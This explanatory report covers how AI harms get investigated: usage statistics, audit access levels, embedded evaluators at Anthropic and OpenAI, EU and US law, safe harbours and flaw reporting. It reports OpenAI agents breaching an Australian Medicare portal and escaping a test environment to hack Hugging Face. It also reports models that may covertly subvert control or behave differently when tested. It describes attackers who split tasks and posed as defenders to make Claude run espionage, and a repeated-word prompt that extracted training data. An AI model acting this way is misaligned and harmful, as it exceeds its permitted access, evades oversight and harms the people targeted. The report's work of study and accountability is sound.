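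| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row.

To get these figures, OpenAI wrote guides describing each kind of conversation, had clinicians review them, and used a detection system to find conversations that matched. Rare events are hard to count even with an accurate system. Suppose 1,500 in every million users really show signs of suicidal planning, and the system detects 1,200 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, it adds about 1,000 false cases, nearly half of all the users it flags. With 700 real cases per million, as in the psychosis row, the false cases would outnumber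 the true ones. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and that its estimates may change materially. It gives no error rates for the detection system, so readers can't correct the estimates.

The announcement is less informative about how ChatGPT replied. OpenAI estimated that an update on 3 October had cut the share of replies falling short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it did not say what the share had been before. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the updated model met the standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI picked those conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the scores don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. Clinicians who rated the replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so the standard itself is uncertain.

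Only OpenAI could have produced the weekly figures, and outsiders can't check them without the same records. The figures are good evidence that at least hundreds of thousands of these conversations happen each week, but not that ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse.

### Misuse and break-ins

Usage records can also reveal harms that people commit with a model. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, noticed suspicious activity on its service. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, and succeeded in a few cases. The group split the attack into tasks that looked innocent and told Claude it was doing defensive security work. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. The company banned the accounts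 and warned the organisations.

A target might have noticed an intruder, but would have struggled to learn that an AI system was carrying out most of the attack. Anthropic could see the instructions the attackers gave the system. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic's report left out the technical traces they needed to check its account or look for the same attackers elsewhere.

When a developer's system causes harm, the people affected may depend on the developer to tell them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

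By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). An incident count like this one can't show how often the agents misbehave.

The developer is not always the first to know about a harm. SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* reported that another OpenAI agent escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI acknowledged this on 21 July 2026, according to the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore. But iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reported that, according to people familiar with the investigation, the agent had spent days hacking and OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. Because a company can hold records of a harm without reading them, the dates of the Medicare breach show how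 long the government went without knowing, but not how long OpenAI had known.

### How hospital records exposed a biased score

Inside data can also come from an organization that uses the software. Obermeyer and colleagues used records from a large academic hospital to find that its software for selecting patients underestimated how sick Black patients were. The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, and included each patient's risk score, along with their later diagnoses, test results and bills.

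The hospital automatically identified patients for its extra-help programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The software did not use race as an input. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so an auditor who checked only the software's assigned task, predicting costs, would have found almost nothing wrong.

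The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with illness instead of cost. To test the explanation, they trained their own models on the hospital's records, changing only what each model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. This comparison is much stronger evidence of a cause than the difference in illness alone.

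The disparity was not limited to one hospital. In the national data that Optum checked, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers later worked with Optum without pay. They had been as independent as external auditors while using records that such auditors rarely get, and Optum cooperated only after they had a result.

### What each level of access can establish

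The hospital study needed records about patients but not the software's internal workings. Other questions require access to a system's internal workings but not records about the people it affects. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access to a system. The table below uses the paper's terms for the first four rows and adds two kinds of evidence that matter for harms to people.

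| Access | What an auditor gets | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any input the auditor sends | That a fault exists, and how often it occurs on a chosen test | Its cause, and its prevalence in real use |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probability of each possible answer | How close the system came to answering differently | Most of the reasons why |
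| White-box | The model itself, to inspect, alter or retrain | Hidden weaknesses, and which internal changes remove a fault | What the developer knew, and whom the fault affected |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, design documents and internal test results | How a fault may have entered the system, and whether the developer had seen signs of it | Whether the documents are complete |
| Records of use and outcomes | Real inputs and outputs, and what happened to people afterwards | Prevalence, and differences between groups | Harms that nobody recorded |
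| Staff | Interviews, meetings and internal discussions | Why the company made a decision, and whether it follows its own rules | Whatever staff don't know or won't say |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing is a poor way to rule out a fault. A language model can receive far more messages than anyone could try, so a tester who finds no harmful reply may not have found the right message. With white-box access, the tester can calculate which small changes to a message would make a harmful reply more likely, and use the results to guide the search. The tester can also retrain the model briefly on harmful examples. If a dangerous ability appears after very little training, the developer had probably suppressed it without removing it.

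A company may reasonably fear that an auditor with a copy of its model will leak it. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests on the company's computers without copying the model, or work in a secure room at its offices, as financial auditors do with confidential accounts. Amsterdam protected personal data in a similar way when its staff ran the journalists' tests and returned only the totals.

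The safety organisation Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders used to test a model mostly in its final form, shortly before release. Those tests could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

More access to a model does not help with every harm. Even a complete copy of Grok would not reveal how many sexualised images people had made with it in private.

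### Assurance levels

Readers of an audit need to know how much access the auditor had and how far the auditor relied on the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to make this clear. The proposal is for audits of the most advanced developers by outsiders with secure access to non-public information.

Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, with access similar to what companies already give some outside testers. At higher levels, the auditor gets more access and has to take less on trust. At level 4, the auditor continuously verifies the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive. Such an audit could be reliable enough to support a treaty between countries. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for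 the most advanced developers.

The levels describe how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusion, not how safe the system is. A level 4 audit could show with great confidence that a model is dangerous, or that it is safe in one respect few people had worried about.

### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Since September 2026 the two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have begun to let outside assessors work in their offices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that month to give evaluators access like an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recalls that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic began with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies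 the internal workings of models).

| Arrangement | Access | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access like an employee's | Risk assessments, including of AI that speeds up AI research | No company veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |
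| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions of the model from one large training run | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI can redact confidential material and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected internal tests | How well those tests detect deception and manipulation | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models it uses only internally |
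| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings | Monitoring and correcting training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. The company wants evaluators to see that evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's staff have company equipment and can use internal tools. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

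Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organization's access is not "employee-like". OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but considers them well short of what Altman promised.

A company that controls access also partly controls which questions outsiders can investigate. METR can choose its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one training run and the access the two have agreed on. If a problem arose in another run, METR might never see it. Transluce's partial remedy is to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

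Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's explanation that its agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing information from staff interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it may also keep a problem out of the report if only one employee reveals it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

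Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. That restriction could matter even more, since the agent that attacked Hugging Face was in testing. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full report, so somebody with authority over the company would learn of a finding about an internal model even though the public would not.

### What inside access has changed so far

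METR has the longest record of this work, and it has publicly disagreed with a company. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little catastrophic risk by automating AI research and development. METR had seen non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

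METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the report and a good deal of other internal data.

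Readers can't retrace much of that reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed material could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions, say that it had relied on redacted evidence and describe in general terms what was missing. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert who saw it might reasonably have reached a different view.

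Earlier redactions had mattered less. In a 2025 review of another Anthropic report, METR judged the company's redactions justified on balance. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, no redactions were important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions the report noted. These reviews had different subjects, so they don't establish a trend. Still, evidence about how fast its research is going is what a company would least like competitors to read, so giving reviewers better access to that evidence may not produce a fuller public report.

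The writer Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't restrain Anthropic at all because it has too few people and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. METR says it is funded by donations, although AI companies have given it access to their models and credits to run them.

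METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence against the charge that the two are too close. But in November both agreed that the present risk was low, so nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded assessor believes a company should stop. Gyges is right that METR has no power to make a company stop. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to bank examiners, but bank examiners work for a government that has that power.

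Anthropic is also working with Accenture, the consultancy that helped build Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate advanced AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

### Whose harms the assessors study

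Almost all of this work concerns catastrophic risk, especially the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Apollo Research is asking whether OpenAI's training rewards models for subverting control, whether tests can provoke this behavior, whether it has happened inside the company and whether anyone would notice. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is explicitly about that kind of risk. Earlier outside tests had a similar focus. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged tests of long-running autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks.

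None of OpenAI's four agreements has discrimination, workers' pay or the treatment of users in crisis as its stated subject. Transluce comes closest, because it will look at manipulation, among other behaviours, and studies child safety in its other work. But its task at OpenAI is to judge the company's own tests, not to find out what happened to users.

Outsiders can at least partly measure a biased advertising system or a chatbot's bad advice, but they can't observe a model that OpenAI uses only internally. A model that evaded control could also harm people who had never used it. If embedded assessors are scarce, it makes sense for them to focus on what nobody else can examine.

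Investigating several harms to communities also requires inside data. Only OpenAI can check how many users in crisis received a dangerous reply, and only Uber can test how its algorithm sets a driver's pay. An embedded assessor could examine such questions, and the evidence would often be easier to interpret than evidence about future loss of control. Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape control, and that companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify.

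Apollo proposes that assessors test specific safety claims by the developer. This gives an audit a clear standard, but if a company never claims that its product is fair to women, or safe for a lonely teenager, the assessor has no claim to test on that subject. Affected communities would need some way to add their own questions to the audit, and the published terms of the OpenAI pilots do not provide one.

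### What the law can compel

An assessor under contract sees what the company agrees to show. European law gives some researchers a right to more. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, they can request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025, and the procedure works as follows:

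1. Researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data.
2. They explain why they need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU, such as discrimination or harm to children, or to assess what the platform is doing about it.
3. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data.
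4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator decides.
5. The researchers must publish their results free of charge.

The non-public data that researchers can request under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act could answer questions that Global Witness could only approach by buying advertisements. A campaign group or newsroom usually can't request this data unless it works with a research organisation, although a separate rule gives a wider range of non-profit researchers access to data that is already public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing access to public data. Article 40 applies to large platforms and search engines, not to AI models as such, so it covers a chatbot only where the chatbot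 is part of one of those services.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

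The Act does not require these developers to hire outside evaluators, but a voluntary code of practice signed by OpenAI and Anthropic does, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The code also sets deadlines for a first incident report, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. The time runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer that is slow to read its own logs can report later.

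The European definition of an incident is broader than most American ones because it covers breaches of fundamental rights, which can include discrimination. But the EU has postponed its main requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or welfare decisions, until December 2027. Lighthouse Reports investigated systems of this kind in Rotterdam and Amsterdam.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also disclose how far they used outside evaluators, though they don't have to use any. The law defines catastrophic risk as starting at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1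 billion of damage, from a single incident, so a chatbot that endangers many users in separate conversations would probably not qualify. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027.

These reports go to a public authority, not to the people harmed. California's law on companion chatbots may eventually give the public something closer to OpenAI's weekly estimates. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Those counts won't include the times a chatbot should have referred a user and didn't.

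## What outside investigation costs and who pays

A developer can search its own records with staff and computers it already has. An outside investigator usually has to raise money first and may then spend months obtaining evidence. There is also some risk that the company will close the investigator's account or sue. People harmed by a system often contribute their time and experiences for little or no pay.

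### Time and money

In earlier investigations of welfare algorithms, Lighthouse Reports fought for more than a year to get code, documents and data. Amsterdam handed over its material at once, but the reporters still spent eight months testing the city's model, partly because city staff had to run some of the tests. When an agency is open, investigators avoid the fight over records, but they still need people who understand code and statistics to do the analysis.

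Foundations pay for much of the outside investigation of AI harms. AI Forensics, which sampled Grok's public images, depends on foundation grants, and so do the Pulitzer Center's fellowships for reporters who investigate AI. Welfare claimants wrongly flagged by a model can't afford to pay for an investigation, and companies have little reason to fund one they don't control.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* surveyed 152 people, 56 of whom had worked on an audit. These auditors ranked cost and companies' unwillingness to take part as their two biggest barriers. Several interviewees said that companies' lawyers discourage audits because they think a company is safer in court if it doesn't know whether its model discriminates. Auditors also seem to repeat one another's work. Only 7% used a standard framework and set of tools, and only seven of the 43 auditors who were asked for a link to their audit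 process supplied any documentation. The survey is weak evidence about external auditors because only 11 respondents had done third-party audits. The other auditors mostly worked for the companies they audited or under contract to them.

Companies can also make evidence more expensive to collect. Twitter ended free access to its data for researchers in 2023, after Elon Musk bought it. Wired reported that the cheapest package for large users would cost $42,000 a month. That September the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an association of academics, journalists and campaign groups, surveyed 167 researchers about the platform, by then called X. According to Reuters, the researchers reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled projects and 27 that had moved to other platforms.

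Some tests are very cheap. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training data, some containing personal information. They did this by asking the model to repeat a single word forever, which could make it start reproducing the data. But several of them worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, and the $200 doesn't include their salaries or the years they had spent learning how to find such flaws.

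### Terms of service and account bans

To find out whether a chatbot will produce hate speech, a tester has to ask for it. Most companies forbid such requests, mainly to deter people who actually want hate speech. In early 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues) reviewed the policies of seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. It found that leading companies' terms prohibited many ordinary safety tests, such as attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and let the company close a tester's account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal.

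"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended the most. It repeatedly closed the accounts of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, who had shown that the generator would produce near-copies of images from films. Midjourney gave him no warning, explanation or refund, and the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts.

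A researcher who fears losing an account may choose a safer subject. Longpre and colleagues report that some people test text instead of images, because offensive pictures are more likely to provoke a response. Others share their findings only with close contacts. Many study models they can download and run themselves, such as Meta's Llama, even though more people may use a model available only through a company's service. These accounts come from researchers and their colleagues who did the work anyway. The sample leaves out people who gave up the idea, so the deterrent effect could be larger than it suggests.

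Companies have since relaxed some of these rules, but in 2025 OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies still required users to get the company's approval before bypassing safeguards. After Nasr and colleagues published their result, ChatGPT began to warn people that asking it to repeat a word forever might break its terms.

American law adds a more serious threat. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a company to sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation, and copyright law forbids people to break technical locks on protected works. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports that a journalist who collects data automatically called the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act probably the biggest barrier to the work. A federal court had ruled in 2020 that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the Act, but other courts disagreed about how far it reaches.

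Companies most often cite privacy when they shut out researchers who collect data from users. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements through a browser extension installed by volunteers. The company said the extension collected information about people who had not agreed to take part, and that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission obliged it to act. A senior official at the commission said the claim about the settlement was inaccurate. The privacy concern is real, because volunteers can consent to share their own screens but not the friends' posts that appear on them. The researchers said they collected advertisements and not friends' posts.

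### X's lawsuits

X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in July 2023 over reports about hate speech on the platform. X alleged that CCDH had broken its terms of service by collecting posts automatically, had used another organisation's login to a commercial database, and had cost X tens of millions of dollars by driving away advertisers. In March 2024 a federal judge dismissed the case and wrote that X was trying to punish CCDH for its speech.

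X appealed. At a 2026 hearing, one appeal judge questioned X's claim for damages and another doubted that CCDH and a second non-profit could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. Judges' questions only roughly indicate how they will rule.

Defending a lawsuit can be expensive even for a group that wins. X also sued Media Matters, an American group that had reported advertisements appearing beside pro-Nazi posts. X said that Media Matters had manipulated its accounts to produce pairings that ordinary users hardly ever saw, so the dispute is partly about how common those pairings were. Media Matters laid off staff in 2024, and The New York Times reported in 2025 that the group had incurred about $15 million in legal fees. Few of the groups that investigate AI could survive a bill of that size.

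Since November 2024, X's terms have also set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone views or collects beyond one million in a day. Most respondents to the coalition's 2023 survey already feared that X would sue them.

### Visa restrictions

In 2025 foreign investigators also began to risk being barred from the United States. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners whom the State Department considered complicit in censoring Americans. In December the department barred five Europeans, according to PBS's *U.S. bars five Europeans it says pressured tech firms*: Imran Ahmed, chief executive of CCDH; Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who lead the German group HateAid; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; and Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner for digital affairs.

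Rubio accused them of organised efforts to coerce American platforms into punishing views they opposed. France and Germany called the bans unacceptable intimidation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Sanctions Former EU Official, Others in Swipe at Europe* (2025). Ahmed is a permanent resident of the United States, so he faced deportation as well as a travel ban. A federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. A month later, his group published its estimate that Grok had made three million sexualised images.

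The government's argument fits Breton best, because he had held public power over the platforms. It partly fits HateAid, because European law requires platforms to prioritize its reports of illegal content. It is weaker for people who only measure what a platform's software does, but groups that do this research often also campaign for platforms to remove content, as CCDH does.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research sued on 9 March 2026, arguing that the policy had grown into a campaign against noncitizens who work on misinformation, fact-checking, content moderation and online safety (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *CITR v Rubio*, 2026). The government replied that the coalition had suffered no injury and that the policy applied to people who help foreign governments censor Americans (Law360, *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al*, 2026).

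On 14 July Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reported that he found the coalition would probably succeed in showing that the policy unlawfully targeted people for protected opinions and work. The coalition then asked him to clarify the order, and the case remains open, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026). The institute, which represents the coalition, believes researchers can for now work without fear of retaliatory visa denials or deportation, but noncitizens planning several years of research in the United States may be less confident.

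### Asking people to find the harm again

Affected people who help with an audit often have to look for the thing that hurt them. Six of the nine teams in Dennler and colleagues' workshop on bias bounties raised risks of taking part. One team distinguished "privacy harm" from "exposure harm". A bounty entry about misgendering, for instance, could reveal that the entrant is transgender, and finding enough examples to win could mean reading hundreds of insults. Another team asked whether bounties were exploitative, since people have to experience a bias to report it.

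Bounty contests may pay outside investigators little. Twitter's 2021 bounty offered $7,000 in total prizes, including $3,500 for the winner. Entrants who don't win a prize in such a contest work for free, while the company can learn from all the entries.

All 12 practitioners whom Deng and colleagues interviewed paid the users who tested their products. They found it easy to set a price for a fixed task, such as labelling sentences as offensive or harmless, but hard to price open-ended exploration, in which someone might spend a day and find nothing. One team dropped a plan to reward high-quality feedback because it couldn't agree on what that meant. Another used stars and a leaderboard, which cost less and which users seemed to enjoy. Payment by results favours people who can afford an unproductive day. Open-ended work is also the most likely to turn up a harm the company hadn't thought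 of.

Users can't be sure what a company will do with their work. One practitioner said the business side would put a complaint from a large, well-known research group ahead of one from a single community college user. Another said a user-written audit report would be extremely useful "if it only goes to us". A third warned that a company that ignores its most marginalised testers risks ethics-washing, which means getting credit for consulting people without acting on what they say.

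Dennler and colleagues propose that communities should own the bounties. One team suggested that local youth centres could look after the data while technology companies supplied tools but had no say in how the bounty was run. Another wanted communities to be able to veto a system entirely. Community ownership would address the worry about companies' motives, but the community would have the added work of recruiting testers, protecting their identities and judging the entries. Without outside money, this could increase the burden on the community.

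Suing a company can also expose a family's private life. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked Adam Raine's parents, who were suing it over his death, for a list of the people who attended his memorial, along with any videos and eulogies. The Raines' lawyers called the request intentional harassment. Courts let defendants seek evidence about a death they deny causing, so a family deciding whether to sue has to expect such requests.

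### The workers who see it first

Before the public uses a chatbot, paid workers have usually read or viewed some of the worst material connected with it. Time magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had labelled passages describing child sexual abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could train software to detect such text. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, paid them roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax. One man said he had recurring visions after reading a passage about the abuse of a child. Sama disputed the workers' account of how much they had to read and said counsellors were available. It ended the contract eight months early.

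Evidence from content moderators suggests how serious the damage can be. In 2024 lawyers for former Facebook moderators in Kenya filed medical reports on 144 of them, all diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder by a psychiatrist. They were suing Meta and Sama, so the figure can't show how common the disorder is among moderators in general. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a similar case covering more than 11,000 American moderators, without admitting wrongdoing.

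These workers could be among the people best informed about an AI system's harms. They see thousands of examples, know the company's written rules and notice where the rules fail. But many have signed confidentiality agreements, and a subcontractor can easily replace them, so they risk their jobs by speaking to a reporter. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which began publishing in 2024, workers in several countries investigated their own workplaces with help from academics. Such projects are rare, and developers' release reports seldom mention these workers' conditions.

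### Whether audits put the burden on the wrong people

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the technology industry, argues that audits place the main burden of accountability on "those with the fewest resources", meaning researchers and even the communities that a system has harmed. Laws that open companies' data to researchers are based on the assumption that plenty of skilled people have the time and money to study it. The institute says there are far too few such people, and that companies benefit from the assumption because it relieves them of responsibility for checking their own products. It also fears that inviting affected people to take part will make an audit look legitimate while demanding even more work from them.

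The costs described so far support much of this, but they don't show that the harms would have been found at lower cost some other way. Nobody at Meta told women that they were missing job advertisements, and xAI did not publish a count of Grok's sexualised images. Without outsiders, both harms might have stayed hidden or looked like a few isolated complaints.

AI Now largely accepts this point. It calls outside audits such as *Gender Shades* and ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS pivotal, and it supports legal protection for researchers and funding for communities that document harms. But it objects to governments relying on audits in place of stricter rules. It prefers firm prohibitions, along with inspections in which a regulator checks whether a company has broken a specific standard.

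Firm rules would help, but somebody still has to notice when a company breaks them. Dutch law already prohibited sex discrimination, yet the equality body acted on Facebook's job advertisements only after Global Witness had paid for a test. If a rule makes the company justify a skew, as Meta then had to, outsiders have less to prove and so spend less, but someone still has to fund the first measurement.

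### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two promises to people who test their systems in good faith.

| | Legal safe harbour | Technical safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| What the company promises | Not to sue under computer-misuse or copyright law, or enforce terms that forbid the test | Not to penalise the tester's account, and to restore it after a mistake |
| Who judges good faith | A court, if it comes to that; never the company alone | Independent reviewers, before the research starts or on appeal |
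| What the tester must do | Report flaws promptly, keep dangerous details secret for an agreed time (usually 90 days) and leave other people's data alone | The same |
| What remains uncovered | Criminal law, such as bans on child sexual abuse images | Researchers whom the company or its partners refuse to approve |

Developers' main objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the legal promise protects only people who can show afterwards that they followed the rules, so a fraudster who used a model to write scams would gain nothing from it. This works less well for blocking accounts, because a company has to decide whether to block a suspicious user while the user is still active. They therefore suggest that universities or non-profits vet researchers, issue them traceable access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. This would spare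 the company most of the vetting, but a freelance journalist or an affected user with no institution could find it hard to get a key.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, though Longpre and colleagues thought the safe harbour's limits were unclear. At that time Anthropic and Meta protected only conventional security research, and each kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for many companies, published a standard promise that its customers can adopt to cover good-faith AI research.

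Signatories to the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to give some independent evaluators free access to a model after release. They also agree not to retaliate against those evaluators for testing it or publishing results if the evaluators follow set rules. The code concerns systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, so it would probably do little for an artist looking for copied film stills.

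In the United States, researchers asked for an exemption from the copyright rule against breaking technical locks so that they could test AI systems for bias and other faults. The government refused in October 2024. The Copyright Office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over accounts, which an exemption would not change. That reasoning supports the technical safe harbour, but no American law requires one.

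### Reporting flaws to everyone concerned

A researcher who finds a fault also needs somewhere to send it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system modelled on software security, where researchers tell a company about a weakness privately and publish once it has had time to make a repair. Nasr and colleagues did this informally when they gave OpenAI about 90 days' notice of the repeated-word flaw. The proposal has three parts:

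1. Researchers fill in a standard form that identifies the system and version, explains how to reproduce the flaw and describes who could be harmed.
2. Each developer runs a reporting programme that accepts all kinds of flaw, including discrimination and dangerous advice, and protects the people who use it.
3. A central body passes the report to every company it may concern, since several products can share the same model and a trick that works on one model often works on others.

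A report about Kumma, the AI teddy bear, would then have reached OpenAI as well as the toymaker, and perhaps other toymakers that used the same model.

Companies worry that such a channel would fill up with false or trivial reports. Curl, a widely used piece of free software, has had this problem. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said in 2025 that only about 5% of that year's security reports had identified a genuine weakness, and that around a fifth were worthless AI-generated text. The project ended its cash rewards for reports in January 2026. A standard form with steps for reproducing the flaw would make bad reports quicker to reject, but it suits a jailbreak better than a pattern of discrimination, which may not appear in any single reply. Publishing the steps too soon could also help people misuse a model, so the proposal keeps some details private at first.

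By late 2026 developers and governments had adopted parts of this, mainly for security. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to share information about weaknesses and threats, but the agreement doesn't include outsiders. From December 2027 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products, probably including talking toys, to have a policy for handling reports of security faults. Neither arrangement gives users a place to report a chatbot that condescends to disabled people. The AI Incident Database might list such a case, but its editors can't make a developer reply.

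### Paying for the work

Developers already pay some outsiders well. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that would defeat a model's safeguards against questions about biological or similar weapons. OpenAI chose the participants and required them to keep their findings confidential, which lowers the risk of misuse but keeps the results from the public. Twitter offered much smaller prizes for demonstrating bias, and few on a comparable scale have followed. Developers tend to reward the discovery of harms they most want to prevent, and an expert in jailbreaks is far more likely to be paid than someone who knows how a chatbot talks to people like them.

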